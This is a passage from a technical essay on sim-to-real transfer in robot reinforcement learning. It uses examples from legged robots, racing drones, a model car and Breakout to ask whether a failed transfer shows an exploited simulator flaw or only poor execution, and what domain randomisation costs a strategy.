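A company that runs all its work on one kind of chip loses nothing if AlphaTensor's algorithm for that chip is slower on others, and it can tune again for the next one. Similarly, Javed and colleagues took the drop in performance on the second robot as a reason to keep learning on each robot, rather than to require one policy that works on all of them.

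The third view is therefore right about tasks whose conditions will vary, and the designers have to say which conditions those are. This is easy for the drone, since any sensible D includes the real drone, and it is fair to call a network trained on a single exact model of it "inadequate".

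## Does the strategy fail, or only its execution?

A policy combines a plan with its execution, and a transfer test runs both at once, so a failed test doesn't show designers how much of the policy to replace. The plan is whatever a person could describe without exact numbers, such as a gait or a racing line. The execution is when each motor acts, how hard, and how strongly the controller corrects an error. The Pong policy that narrowly missed the ball on Javed and colleagues' second robot still played the same way, but its execution was off. The drone network that Ferede and colleagues trained without variation missed gates on the figure-eight, which could mean that it flew a bad line or that it flew a good line with bad timing.

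Calling a failed strategy an exploit implies that its plan depended on something false. A motor that responds 15 milliseconds late is not evidence of that. The most direct way to find out what broke is to correct the model, retrain, and see what works. Several robotics teams have done this, though only to make their robots run faster or jump better.

### Gaits that worked after a correction

An early case is Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors in each leg. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained its gaits in a simulator that modeled the motors and delays inaccurately. Simulated commands took effect instantly, while on the real robot 15 to 19 milliseconds typically passed before the neural network received the result of its command. The simulated motors also stayed stable under settings that made real ones oscillate. Switching to the textbook formula for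 an ideal motor wasn't enough. The real Minitaur often sank onto its feet under a controller that worked in simulation, because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises and the formula omits this limit. Tan and colleagues then gave the simulator the measured delays and a torque curve that levels off.

One of their gaits, a trot, is unusually helpful here because the formula for the controller keeps the plan and the execution apart:

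a(t, o) = ā(t) + π(o).

The leg command a is the sum of a fixed rhythm ā(t), which the designers wrote, and a correction π(o), which a neural network computes from the sensor readings o. For the trot, the rhythm was a pair of sine curves that moved diagonally opposite legs together. The network could change each leg's swing and extension by at most 0.25 radians. With the rhythm alone, the real robot could not move forward because it immediately lost its balance and sat down on its rear legs.

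The team trained 100 controllers per experiment and ran the best three on the robot, three times each. Controllers trained in the uncorrected simulator scored well in simulation but poorly on the robot, even when their training had included random shoves. Controllers trained with the same shoves in the corrected simulator scored about the same in both places. The rhythm and the reward were the same throughout, so the trot was not the problem. Leaving either the motor model or the delay out of the simulator made the controllers fail again. Even with both, some controllers failed on the robot until the team cut the network's inputs from twelve numbers to four, which describe the body's tilt and how fast it is changing.

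For the other gait, the designers set the rhythm to zero and let training find its own gait. Training in the uncorrected simulator produced a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. Training in the corrected one produced a gallop, which reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot. So the correction made the trot work on the robot, but it led training to a different gait in place of the walk. Tan and colleagues suspect that the original motor model was too heavily damped for agile movement. If so, the simulator's flaw had kept training from finding a strategy that works on the robot.

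*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes an even more complete collapse. The researchers' method used a motor model learned from recorded data. For comparison, they trained policies in the same way with an idealised motor model and with one they had tuned by hand for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step without falling, and the limbs shook violently. The likely cause was that the models got the motor delays wrong, but a tester might take so complete a collapse as strong evidence of a cheat.

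A crude model can also be good enough for learning if someone adjusts the result. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) trained a simulated Minitaur with the unrealistic motor formula, then tested it in a simulator with the levelling-off curve, which stood in for the real robot. A single policy trained to be robust sank to the ground. Another method learned a family of strategies under the crude formula, then searched for the one that worked best in the new conditions, and this transferred successfully. The robust policy's failure therefore did not mean that training with the wrong motor formula had produced nothing usable.

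Recent work has repeated the exercise on faster machines. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a running policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They ran it on the hardware through four sequences of speed commands, five times each, and then adjusted the simulator until simulated runs looked like the recorded ones. They compared the overall distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and commands, because small errors accumulate and two runs soon drift apart, which would have made a moment-by-moment comparison misleading. They adjusted only eight numbers, two for joint friction and six for how much torque the knees can deliver at each speed.

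The team then trained a new policy in the adjusted simulator, with minor changes to the reward weights. This single round raised Spot's sustained speed from 3.7 to 5.2 m/s, compared with 1.6 m/s for the manufacturer's default controller. Gaits with a flight phase, in which all four feet leave the ground, had previously failed on the hardware and now worked. Rejecting these gaits after the first attempt would have ruled out the fastest running yet seen from Spot. However, the reward encouraged a particular pattern of footfalls, so training didn't rediscover the gait unaided.

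Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, left the choice of plan to people altogether. They filmed athletic movements, converted them into motions for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and trained policies to follow each motion in simulation. On the real robot the policies followed them, but not well. The team recorded these attempts and trained a second network, Δ, to adjust the commands inside the simulator until the simulated robot moved as the real one had:

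next state = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a)),

where s is the robot's current state, a is the policy's command and f_sim is the original simulator. If the simulated motors are too strong, so that the robot can jump in simulation and not in reality, Δ learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated jump fails too. The team then froze Δ inside the simulator, continued training the original policy with the same reward, and put the result on the robot without Δ.

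On a kick, the average error in body position fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm. On the "Silencer", a basketball player's one-legged celebration that was not in the data for Δ, it fell from 159 to 112 mm. At least 18 percent of the original error on the kick and 30 percent on the Silencer therefore came from execution, since the robot was still attempting the same movement. The rest is harder to attribute to either strategy or execution, because on the real robot the team could correct only the commands to the ankles.

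### A racing line with no slack

Separating plan from execution is harder when the plan is itself a matter of timing. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three ways to fly a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible:

- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then corrects the drone whenever it departs from that timetable.
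- Contouring control plans a path but no timetable, and trades progress along the path against distance from it.
- The learned policy has neither. Its reward is the distance gained towards the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for spinning, with a larger penalty for a crash and a bonus for finishing.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. The team tested them on that nominal model, in a more realistic simulation and on a real drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of flights that succeeded.

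| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | none finished | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | none finished | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest on the nominal model, but even there it succeeded in fewer than half of its flights, because the team varied the starting position, thrust and drag. Its plan uses all the available motor power at every moment, so, like the full-force one-metre move, it leaves nothing in reserve to correct errors.

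The learned policy had trained on randomised versions of the model, which might explain its success. To remove that advantage, Song and colleagues trained two policies without randomisation, using the same learning algorithm. They rewarded one for following the fastest timetable and the other for progress through the gates. On the nominal model, the timetable policy matched the optimal lap time of 4.9 s. On the realistic model it failed, and so did the conventional controller that followed the same timetable. The gate-progress policy passed every gate, flying closer to their centres. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning outperformed the conventional method because it had a better objective, since it was no better at minimising the same tracking error.

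When two quite different controllers fail on the same timetable, the problem is more likely in the timetable than in the controllers. The timetable still isn't an exploit in any obvious sense, because the designers asked for the shortest possible lap. Song and colleagues warn that a timetable computed from an approximate model may be impossible for the physical drone to follow. If so, the 4.92 seconds was partly a result of simulator error, as the distance covered by a simulated gait can be.

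Earlier researchers had made the same approach work on a real drone by planning with less thrust than the motors can deliver. Every flight then succeeded, but the lap time was 6.12 s, 14 percent slower than the learned policy's 5.35 s. The learned policy gets its margin for error with less loss of speed because it has no fixed schedule to keep, so it can use full power and still adapt. On a more powerful drone, it reached full throttle and completed all 15 laps, three of them on an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply.

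### A plan that only the observers had

In these robot cases, the designers knew the plan because they had written it down or could see it in the footfalls. The Atari game Breakout shows what happens when that knowledge is missing. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing one column opens a tunnel through which the ball can reach the space above the wall and destroy many bricks quickly. Since a 2015 paper by DeepMind researchers, tunnelling has been a favourite example of a high-level strategy that an agent discovered by itself.

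Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined the evidence for this. Researchers often support such claims with saliency maps, heat maps that show which parts of the screen most affect a network's output. In one Breakout frame, the map highlighted the area around the tunnel, as it should if the agent were aiming there. Atrey and colleagues then mirrored the wall, which moved the tunnel to the other side, but the highlighted area didn't follow it, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

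The mirrored-wall experiment measured heat maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't show that the strategy vanished when the layout changed. In Amidar, a maze game, Atrey and colleagues changed the score shown on the screen, which has no effect on the rules. When the displayed score jumped about, the agent collected less reward, typically because it died earlier, yet the heat maps hardly changed. If behaviour can change while the map stays the same, a changed map doesn't prove changed behaviour. The mirrored-wall result does undermine the reason people had for believing that the agent aimed at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from papers that used saliency maps, and only three came with any more direct experiment.

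Tosch, Clary and colleagues did test the behaviour in a related project, *Toybox* (2019), which rebuilt Breakout so that they could edit the game at any moment. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel, and measured how long a trained agent took to make that hit. An agent that understood tunnels should have aimed at the last brick wherever it was. This agent was very quick in one central column and a little slower in the column to its left and for some bricks at the upper left. The remaining bricks all took about as long as each other. Tosch and colleagues saw the agent send the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like.

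The same agent coped with most changes to the ball's starting angle, including angles it may never have met in training. Its skill at returning the ball therefore tolerated change, but tunnelling looks like a by-product of habit, since a player who keeps hitting the same spot will eventually make a hole there. Tosch and colleagues tested one agent with one learning algorithm, and the agent that became famous in 2015 used a different algorithm and might have done better. But an observer who moved the tunnel and saw no tunnelling from the agent they tested would have learned that it had no tunnelling strategy, so neither "exploit" nor "fragile strategy" would be the right label.

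### Retraining as a test

The robot teams' procedure suggests a more discriminating test than a single transfer, though this is an inference from their work and not an established method. For a strategy that has failed after a change, the test would go as follows.

1. Describe the suspect plan without mentioning timings or gains, and check by intervention, as Tosch and colleagues did, that the policy really follows it.
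2. Correct the model, or remove the suspected flaw, and leave everything else about the training alone.
3. Train again from scratch, several times under the old conditions and several times under the new ones.
4. Compare how often the plan appears, and run the retrained policies in the conditions that broke the original.

The notation from earlier makes clear what this adds. Let P be the set of all policies that carry out the plan, and let J*_real(P) be the highest real score that any of them can achieve. The loss that a transfer test measures for a policy π in P then splits into two parts:

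J_sim(π) − J_real(π) = [J_sim(π) − J*_real(P)] + [J*_real(P) − J_real(π)].

The first bracket is the loss that no change of timing or gains could recover, and the second is the loss that better execution of the same plan would recover. A transfer test measures only their sum. Retraining gives an estimate of J*_real(P) that is usually too low, because training may not find the best version of a plan.

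In the one-metre move, braking 20 milliseconds late raised the time from 2.00 s to 2.44 s. If a designer adds this delay to the model, the plan stays the same except that the order to brake is sent 20 milliseconds sooner, and the object again stops on the mark after 2.00 s. The first bracket is therefore zero, and the whole loss of 0.44 s was due to execution. The closest example on a real machine is Spot's flight-phase running, which failed at first but worked after the team corrected the model and retrained.

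If a strategy is an exploit, the plan should disappear once the flaw it relies on is corrected. Helff and colleagues showed this on a small scale in training runs on train puzzles, where correcting the checker was enough to prevent the shortcuts.

Results from a physical robot are harder to interpret. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to throw, lift and drag. They warn that a reward such as throwing a ball as far as possible can lead a policy to exploit errors in the simulator. To address this, they used real recordings to learn a correction to the arm's simulated motors. In tests with the arm on a fixed base, the correction brought simulated and real throwing distances closer together and gave longer real throws than standard methods did. This could mean that the correction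 stopped the policies from exploiting simulator errors, or that the uncorrected policies were already throwing sensibly but with the wrong torque. Only a comparison of the throwing motions before and after the correction could distinguish these explanations.

If a plan doesn't return after retraining in a corrected simulator, that doesn't prove it was an exploit either. Minitaur's slow walk wasn't a cheat, but it disappeared once the simulator was right because a gallop had become available and scored better. With Tan and colleagues' formula for the controller, a tester can write the old plan into the fixed rhythm ā(t) and retrain only the correction π(o). This shows whether the plan can work in the corrected model, even if training would no longer produce it. A robot given the slow walk would probably walk slowly, while one given the hooked-leg slide in a simulator with proper contact forces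 would probably go nowhere.

| After the correction | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|
| The plan returns and now works | Only the execution had failed |
| The plan returns and still fails | Another flaw remains, or the plan has no slack |
| The plan doesn't return, but works when prescribed | It was sound, and a better plan has replaced it |
| The plan doesn't return, and fails when prescribed | It depended on the flaw |

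### Where retraining misleads

The test can take a lot of work. Perturbing a simulation takes minutes, but correcting a model requires data from a real machine. Miller and colleagues needed only 20 recorded runs. Gao and colleagues broke two humanoid robots while collecting their data and estimated that correcting the whole body would take more than 400 recorded movements, so they corrected only the ankles, using 100. A team that only wants to know whether one odd gait is a cheat may find it easier to discard the gait.

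Correcting one flaw can also leave others in place or add new ones. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators trained on recordings of a walking robot. They predicted new recordings accurately but were useless for training policies. None of the 10,000 recorded rows of data contained a fall, so the simulators hardly ever predicted one. Policies fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes inside the single-network versions, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes outside them. The researchers rebuilt the simulator as a group of five predictors trained on the same data. One resulting policy avoided falling by standing still, and another fell every time. Walking didn't return in either case, so a tester who applied the table above would have wrongly concluded that ordinary walking depended on a flaw.

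Fitting a simulator's physical parameters to the robot is a standard repair, but it can make a policy worse. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real robot and fitted parameters such as mass and motor gains to it. On the hardest movements, policies that continued training after this repair had an average error of 165 mm, against 148 mm with no repair. Some flaws left in a simulator do no harm. Miller and colleagues never modelled the limits on Spot's power supply, which slowed the real legs as they swung, but the flight phase still returned.

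The way a team gathers its data can bias the result towards the old strategy. Miller, Gao and their colleagues recorded their own first policies, so their corrections are most accurate for movements like the ones those policies already made. Any rival strategy has to train in a part of the simulator that nobody has checked. Fey and colleagues avoided this by driving the arm's motors with regular waves and random torques instead of a trained policy, but these motions are somewhat less realistic about how an athletic throw loads the joints.

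A plan may also return after retraining for reasons unrelated to its soundness. Gao and colleagues rewarded the robot for following a filmed movement and continued training from the old policy instead of starting afresh, so the movement was bound to return. Chance also affects the result. When Tan and colleagues repeated their gallop training with different settings and random seeds, most runs produced a gallop, but a few produced a trot, a pace or gaits that are rare in animals. A tester who retrains only once could therefore miss a plan that would have returned in most other runs.

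Retraining after correcting a flaw can show only that a plan doesn't depend on that flaw. An exploit returns if the tester corrects the wrong thing. The boat that circles for points, for example, would still circle in perfectly simulated water, so someone still has to judge what the designers wanted. A plan that passes this test isn't necessarily fit for use either. Given a perfect model of the racing drone, a planner would again use all the thrust at every moment. The new path would differ slightly and be entirely legitimate, but an old battery would still be enough to crash the drone.

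## What randomised training costs a good strategy

Engineers who want a drone to cope with an old battery usually use domain randomisation, giving some of the simulated drones weak batteries during training. If good strategies tolerate small changes, this should remove the exploits and leave the good strategies intact. If good strategies are often fragile, it will slow some of them down and remove others during training, so the designers may never learn that those strategies existed.

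### The objective, applied to one corner

Ordinary training in a simulator looks for the policy with the highest average total reward under the nominal model. Randomised training draws a new set of dynamics ξ from a distribution p at the start of each run, and looks for the policy with the highest average over all of them:

J_DR(π) = E_{ξ∼p}[J_ξ(π)],

where J_ξ(π) is the average total reward of policy π under dynamics ξ. The policy that is best for the nominal model gets no special credit for that.

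A car in a bend slides outwards if it goes faster than √(μgr), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and r is the radius of the bend. On the nominal track, the radius is 50 m and the friction is 0.9, so the limit is 21.0 m/s. Suppose that the policy only chooses a speed for this bend, and that its score is that speed if the car gets round and zero if it slides off. The best policy on the nominal track is then 21.0 m/s. This is a legitimate strategy, not an exploit, and a racing driver would aim for the same speed.

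The friction now varies evenly between 0.8 and 1.0 from run to run. At 21.0 m/s the car slides off whenever the friction is below 0.9, which is half the time, so its average score is 10.5. At 19.8 m/s it gets round every time. Going 0.1 m/s faster would add half a percent to the speed but make the car slide off in 4 percent of runs, so 19.8 m/s is the best fixed speed.

| Friction | Best fixed speed | Loss of speed | Average score at 21.0 m/s | Crash penalty needed |
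|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 exactly | 21.0 m/s | none | 21.0 | none |
| 0.9 ± 0.1 | 19.8 m/s | 6% | 10.5 | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.9 ± 0.2 | 18.5 m/s | 12% | 10.5 | 5.3 m/s |
| 0.9 ± 0.3 | 17.2 m/s | 18% | 10.5 | 8.6 m/s |

The last column is for a milder score, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the speed for a crash. Below the penalty shown, the best policy drives faster than the speed in the table and accepts some crashes. Above it, the best policy drives at a speed that is safe on the slipperiest track in the range. The 21.0 m/s policy then scores badly because it suits the nominal track, and the training average includes many others.

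In this example, any variation in friction causes a loss, which grows roughly in proportion to the range of friction, because the best speed is right at a hard limit, as the fastest one-metre move was. At a flat optimum, such as a car's most economical speed, a small range would cause almost no loss.

The variation itself slows the car very little. A driver who knew the friction before each run, and drove at the limit every time, would average 20.9 m/s over the widest friction range. Almost all of the drop from 21.0 to 17.2 m/s therefore comes from not knowing the friction.

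### Two racing drones

Ferede and colleagues, whose unrandomised network missed most of its gates on the real drone, also measured how much performance randomisation sacrifices, using a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter. The 3-inch model has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one, and its motors spin about 50 percent faster. The reward was similar in form to the one Song and colleagues used for their learned policy, with a ten-point penalty for a collision.

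They trained four networks for each drone, with randomisation of up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. At the start of each simulated flight, they multiplied every parameter of the drone's model by its own random factor, which could differ from 1 by up to that percentage. They trained a ninth network on ranges wide enough to include both drones. Each network then made three twelve-second flights on the real course, with a battery that was full for the first flight and nearly empty for the third. The simulated rewards below are averages over 1,000 flights on the nominal model, and the real rewards and speeds are averages of the three flights.

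| Drone | Variation in training | Simulated reward | Real reward | Real gates | Real mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch | 0% | 78.6 | 8.1 | 5–7 | 6.5 m/s |
| 3-inch | 10% | 77.6 | 59.7 | 38–39 | 7.1 m/s |
| 3-inch | 20% | 69.0 | 55.6 | 35–36 | 6.5 m/s |
| 3-inch | 30% | 60.0 | 53.6 | 37 | 6.4 m/s |
| 3-inch | Both drones | 64.7 | 49.3 | 31 | 6.4 m/s |
| 5-inch | 0% | 99.4 | 13.0 | 8–13 | 7.3 m/s |
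| 5-inch | 10% | 92.8 | 72.2 | 46–47 | 8.7 m/s |
| 5-inch | 20% | 88.3 | 71.3 | 48–49 | 8.1 m/s |
| 5-inch | 30% | 74.0 | 62.9 | 41–42 | 7.0 m/s |
| 5-inch | Both drones | 76.8 | 61.1 | 46 | 7.8 m/s |

In simulation, every increase in variation lowers the reward, as in the corner. The network trained with 30 percent variation earns about a quarter less reward than the unrandomised network. Even the smallest amount of randomisation looks harmful in the simulated column alone.

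The 10 percent networks earned 1 percent less simulated reward than the unrandomised ones on the small drone and 7 percent less on the large one, but five to eight times as much on the real drones. The unrandomised networks could not earn their extra simulated reward in reality. It is harder to tell whether the 10 percent networks also lost a good strategy, because nobody trained a network without variation on a more accurate model, and such a network might have flown faster than any of these.

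Widening the randomisation from 10 to 30 percent reduced the real-world reward by 10 percent on the small drone and 13 percent on the large one, and the mean speed by 10 and 19 percent. The wider training made the drones slower than they could fly, as the 10 percent networks had shown on the same hardware.

The gate counts don't follow the speeds exactly. On the small drone, the 30 percent network was slower than the 20 percent one but passed one or two more gates in the same time, so it must have flown a shorter path. On the large drone, the 20 percent network passed the most gates, although the 10 percent network had a higher reward. With one network per setting, differences this small may also be due to chance.

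Giving up some speed can let one network fly two different drones. Networks trained for one drone crashed in almost every simulated flight of the other, even when trained with 30 percent variation, while the network trained for both flew both real drones. On the small drone it passed 31 gates, about a fifth fewer than the best single-drone network. On the large one it passed 46, as many as the single-drone network trained with 10 percent variation passed in two of its three flights.

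The reward, as well as the randomization, kept these networks from the fastest line. Ferede and colleagues calculated that the quickest possible lap for the large drone's model, leaving out drag, was 1.07 s, or 1.53 s if the path had to go through the centres of the gates. Their reward measured progress towards the centres, so it steered the networks away from the line that clips the edges, whatever the range of the parameters. They suggest a reward that encourages flying closer to the edges.

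### A model car and a humanoid

In the drone experiment, all the parameters varied together. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) tested friction separately in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*. They trained policies for a one-eighth-scale racing car on a 17 m track, one metre wide, in a simulator they had fitted to 36 minutes of an expert's driving. At the start of each simulated run, they multiplied parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10 percent. For some policies they varied only friction, and for others they varied every parameter of the car, including its mass and weight distribution.

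Each policy then drove 20 laps on the real track. The researchers recorded lap times and a measure of how far and for how long the car strayed over the edge. More variation in friction made the laps slower but reduced straying, as the corner would lead one to expect. Varying everything led to slower laps and more straying than varying friction alone.

They settled on 2 percent variation in friction, which they judged an acceptable compromise. By the square-root rule, a driver who allows for friction 4 percent below nominal gives up only about 2 percent of cornering speed. The policy trained with this variation averaged 5.77 s a lap. An established planning controller that used the same model of the car averaged 5.80 s, and the expert, who had come fifth in a Polish championship for radio-controlled cars, averaged 5.94 s. The strategy evidently remained very good with a small amount of randomization.

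A randomisation range can also be too narrow. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three sets of ranges for TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid robot weighing about 100 kg. They trained the policies in one simulator and measured how closely the policies followed a commanded walking speed in another, so the results show transfer between simulators, not to hardware.

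| Ranges | Friction and mass | Motor strength | Delay | Forward speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | ±40% | ±20% | up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The wide ranges raised the error in forward speed by about a third over the reference, and the narrow ones raised it by about 70 percent. Errors in sideways walking and turning were much the same under all three. Cha and colleagues attribute the wide ranges' higher error to conservative behaviour, but choosing the narrow ranges to avoid that conservatism would have produced an even larger error.

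### How a winning team set its ranges

There is no formula for the right range of randomisation, and even very successful teams find it by trying several. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 against other autonomous drones and then beat three human world champions. The team chose the amount of randomisation as a compromise between robustness and performance, and trained a series of networks during the competition. Each network is named after its best time over the two-lap race, so M16 took between 16 and 17 seconds and M23 between 23 and 24.

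| Parameter | M16 | M17 | M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | ±15% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Top motor speed | ±15% | ±33% | ±40% |
| Drag, linear part | ±20% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Motor lag | ±30% | ±50% | ±55% |
| Roll response to each motor | ±45% | ±40% | ±50% |

M23, the most reliable network, completed 88 percent of its 43 flights. M16, the fastest, trained with much narrower ranges than the others for thrust, drag and top motor speed, which limit how fast the drone can go. Its range for the response to roll commands, which matters more for staying upright, was as wide as the others'.

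The difference in speed can't all be attributed to the ranges, because the team changed other things too. M22 and M23 earned no extra reward for progress above 10 m/s, and M16 started from the trained M17 instead of from scratch. The table is consistent with the idea that wide ranges reduce performance most where the strategy is already at a limit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranges.

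MonoRace is also evidence that randomization doesn't remove every daring strategy, since the one that beat the champions was both fast and fairly tolerant of parameter changes. On the fastest lap, the drone stayed stable even though the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the nominal model, sometimes by more than 30 percent. When Bahnam and colleagues varied every parameter by 30 percent in simulation, M16 still succeeded in 94 percent of flights, although its training had covered only half that variation in thrust.

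### Whether memory would recover the speed

If most of the loss in the corner comes from not knowing the friction, a policy that could estimate the friction while driving should recover most of it. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the slower laps of their heavily randomised policies to the network's inability to identify which version of the car it is driving. Its input is the car's current state and its last command, without a longer history, so it has to drive in a way that suits every version.

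The theory behind this explanation is straightforward. Let J_now be the best average reward for policies that see only the present state, J_mem the best for policies that also remember the past, and J_known the best for policies that receive the true dynamics. A policy can always ignore information, so

J_now ≤ J_mem ≤ J_known.

A policy with memory can narrow down the dynamics from what it observes. After a history h of states and actions, the probability of dynamics ξ is proportional to p(ξ) × P_ξ(h), where P_ξ(h) is the probability of that history under ξ. In the corner with the widest friction range, J_now is 17.2 m/s and J_known is 20.9 m/s. If the friction stays the same for 20 laps, and the car takes the corner at 17.2 m/s on the first lap, learns the friction during that lap, and takes the corner at 20.9 m/s on the other 19, it averages 20.7 m/s.

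Learning the friction may be difficult, because a car well below the limit of grip handles much the same on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 as on one with 1.1. A cautious first lap therefore gives little information, and the policy may have to drive closer to the limit to reveal it. Memory doesn't help in a task with one corner and no second lap.

There are few general guarantees on how much performance a policy loses between simulation and reality. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) call Chen and colleagues' analysis of domain randomization preliminary because it needs assumptions about how the possible dynamics relate to each other. As far as Xu and Tran know, every proven bound on this loss requires at least a finite set of actions. A motor voltage can take any value in a range, so these bounds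 don't cover a drone or a car controlled by motor voltage.

The closest test of the memory explanation gave evidence against it. Ferede and colleagues trained versions of their network that also received its last one, two or three actions, or the same number of past states, some spaced a tenth of a second apart. Other versions received the true parameters of the simulated drone, either exactly or with 10 or 20 percent noise. In 1,000 runs of each version, none did clearly better than the network that received only the present state.

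The results for the versions given the true parameters are the most surprising, because those versions didn't need memory. By the inequality above, their best achievable performance is at least as high as the plain network's. Either it is barely higher, or training didn't reach it. Ferede and colleagues suspect the second, and suggest training for longer, adjusting the training settings or presenting the parameters differently.

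The ceiling may be little higher for a drone, though. The network reads the drone's speed, tilt and propeller speeds many times a second, so it soon detects the effect of a weak motor and can raise the motor command to compensate. A car that has begun to slide has no grip left to use. On this view, the car researchers could be right about friction and Ferede and colleagues right about most of a drone's parameters. The exception would be a drone at full throttle, which, like the sliding car, has nothing left to compensate with.

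Czechmanowski and colleagues didn't train a policy with memory, so their explanation is a reasonable but untested guess. The humanoid is a third case, and it suggests that memory alone is not enough. Cha and colleagues used a policy with a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of past observations, and trained it to reconstruct quantities the robot can't measure. The policy was still less accurate when trained on the wide ranges than on the reference ranges. The difference might have been larger without memory, but they don't report that comparison.

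The missing experiment would train three policies for the model car on the same range of friction, one with only the present state, one with memory and one with the true friction as an input. If the third lapped no faster than the first on the real track, the speed lost to randomised training would have to come from something other than not knowing the friction, most likely a harder training problem.

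### Ways to reduce the cost

The most direct remedy is to measure the machine better and randomise less. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) advises engineers who need precision to identify the important dynamics first and then vary only what remains uncertain. In the corner example, a team that had measured the friction to within 0.02 could drive at 20.8 m/s and lose 1 percent. The corrected simulators for Spot and the Unitree G1 served the same purpose.

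When Czechmanowski and colleagues left the lag of a model car's steering and drive motors out of the simulator, its average lap time rose from 5.77 to 6.79 s. The policy trained with the lag steered earlier to compensate. They conclude that randomization can't fully compensate for an inaccurate model. Measurement also has limits, because the friction of a real track changes with temperature and dust.

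Lee also warns against random combinations of parameters that no real machine would have. Such combinations may explain why the network for both drones scored higher in simulation on each drone than the 30 percent networks, although it trained on far wider ranges. Its training varied the four motors' effects on roll and pitch around a shared value, whereas the 30 percent training varied each motor separately, so one could be much stronger than its neighbour. A lopsided drone is harder to fly fast than one that is uniformly weak. This explanation is an inference, and on the real drones the 30 percent networks scored slightly higher.

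Another option is to change what varies. Cha and colleagues argue that randomising a simulator's parameters amounts to adding extra torques at the robot's joints, but only torques of the kinds that the simulator's equations can produce. Their method adds the torques directly:

1. At the start of each simulated run, it gives a small neural network fresh random weights.
2. At each step, this network turns the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 N m at the joints and a push of up to 80 N on the body.
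3. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, so training always includes the nominal robot.

On the undisturbed robot in the second simulator, the new method had a forward speed error of 0.134 m/s, against 0.201 m/s for ordinary randomization. In tests with ranges 10 percent wider than those of ordinary training, it succeeded in 98.4 percent of runs, against 89.5 percent. On a soft gym mat, the real robot fell with every policy from ordinary randomization and with none from the new method. The results come from the team that proposed the method and cover one robot, but they are a counterexample to any general rule that robustness must reduce accuracy.

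A fixed strategy that does well on undisturbed runs can still lose to a cautious one when only half of the runs are undisturbed. If half of the cornering runs used the nominal track and half used the widest friction range, the 21.0 m/s policy would average 15.8, less than the cautious policy's 17.2. The mixture helps a policy that can tell the two kinds of run apart and respond differently.

Xu and Tran trained a cart to swing a pendulum upright and balance it by driving back and forth on a short track. Their balancing policy, trained on one accurate model without randomization, worked on the real cart immediately and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. Their swing-up policy, trained in much the same way, worked in simulation but not in the laboratory. The voltage jumped between −10 and +10 V in less than a twentieth of a second, the cart slipped, and its plastic wheel broke within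 two seconds. Teams can also widen the randomization ranges gradually.

The swing-up had seemed to be working until then. Xu and Tran suspect that noise and errors in the model caused the failure, but their equations also leave out wheel slip, and varying the masses and friction would not have added it. They added a filter that smooths the voltage, which they regard as critical for protecting the equipment. They then randomised the parameters that most affected the result, widening the ranges steadily over a fixed number of training runs. The new policy swung the pendulum up with enough energy in all their experiments.

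A fixed timetable makes training harder regardless of how well the policy is doing. Lee suggests that designers can instead use success rates to decide when to make training harder, while keeping some of the easier cases. For a strategy near a limit, success is at best an incomplete signal. In the corner example, a policy can succeed on any range of friction by slowing down, so a rule that widens the range as long as the car stays on the road would keep widening it until the car crawls. A better rule would also track the speed on the nominal track. If the designers accept losing at most 5 percent of that speed, they have to stop widening the range at about ±0.09.

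A policy can also adapt after training. Ferede and colleagues cite earlier work in which one network estimates a drone's properties in flight and passes the estimate to another that controls the drone, although only when the drone is close to hovering. Javed and colleagues let their Atari robot keep learning on each new machine. Either approach lets a policy fit one machine precisely without having trained only for that machine, but the policy flies or plays badly for some time while it adapts.

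### When the cost is small and when the best strategy disappears

Under randomization, a car can still use a weaker form of the good strategy in the corner by taking the same line a little more slowly. Some strategies have no weaker form, such as jumping a gap, where a robot either reaches the other side or falls in.

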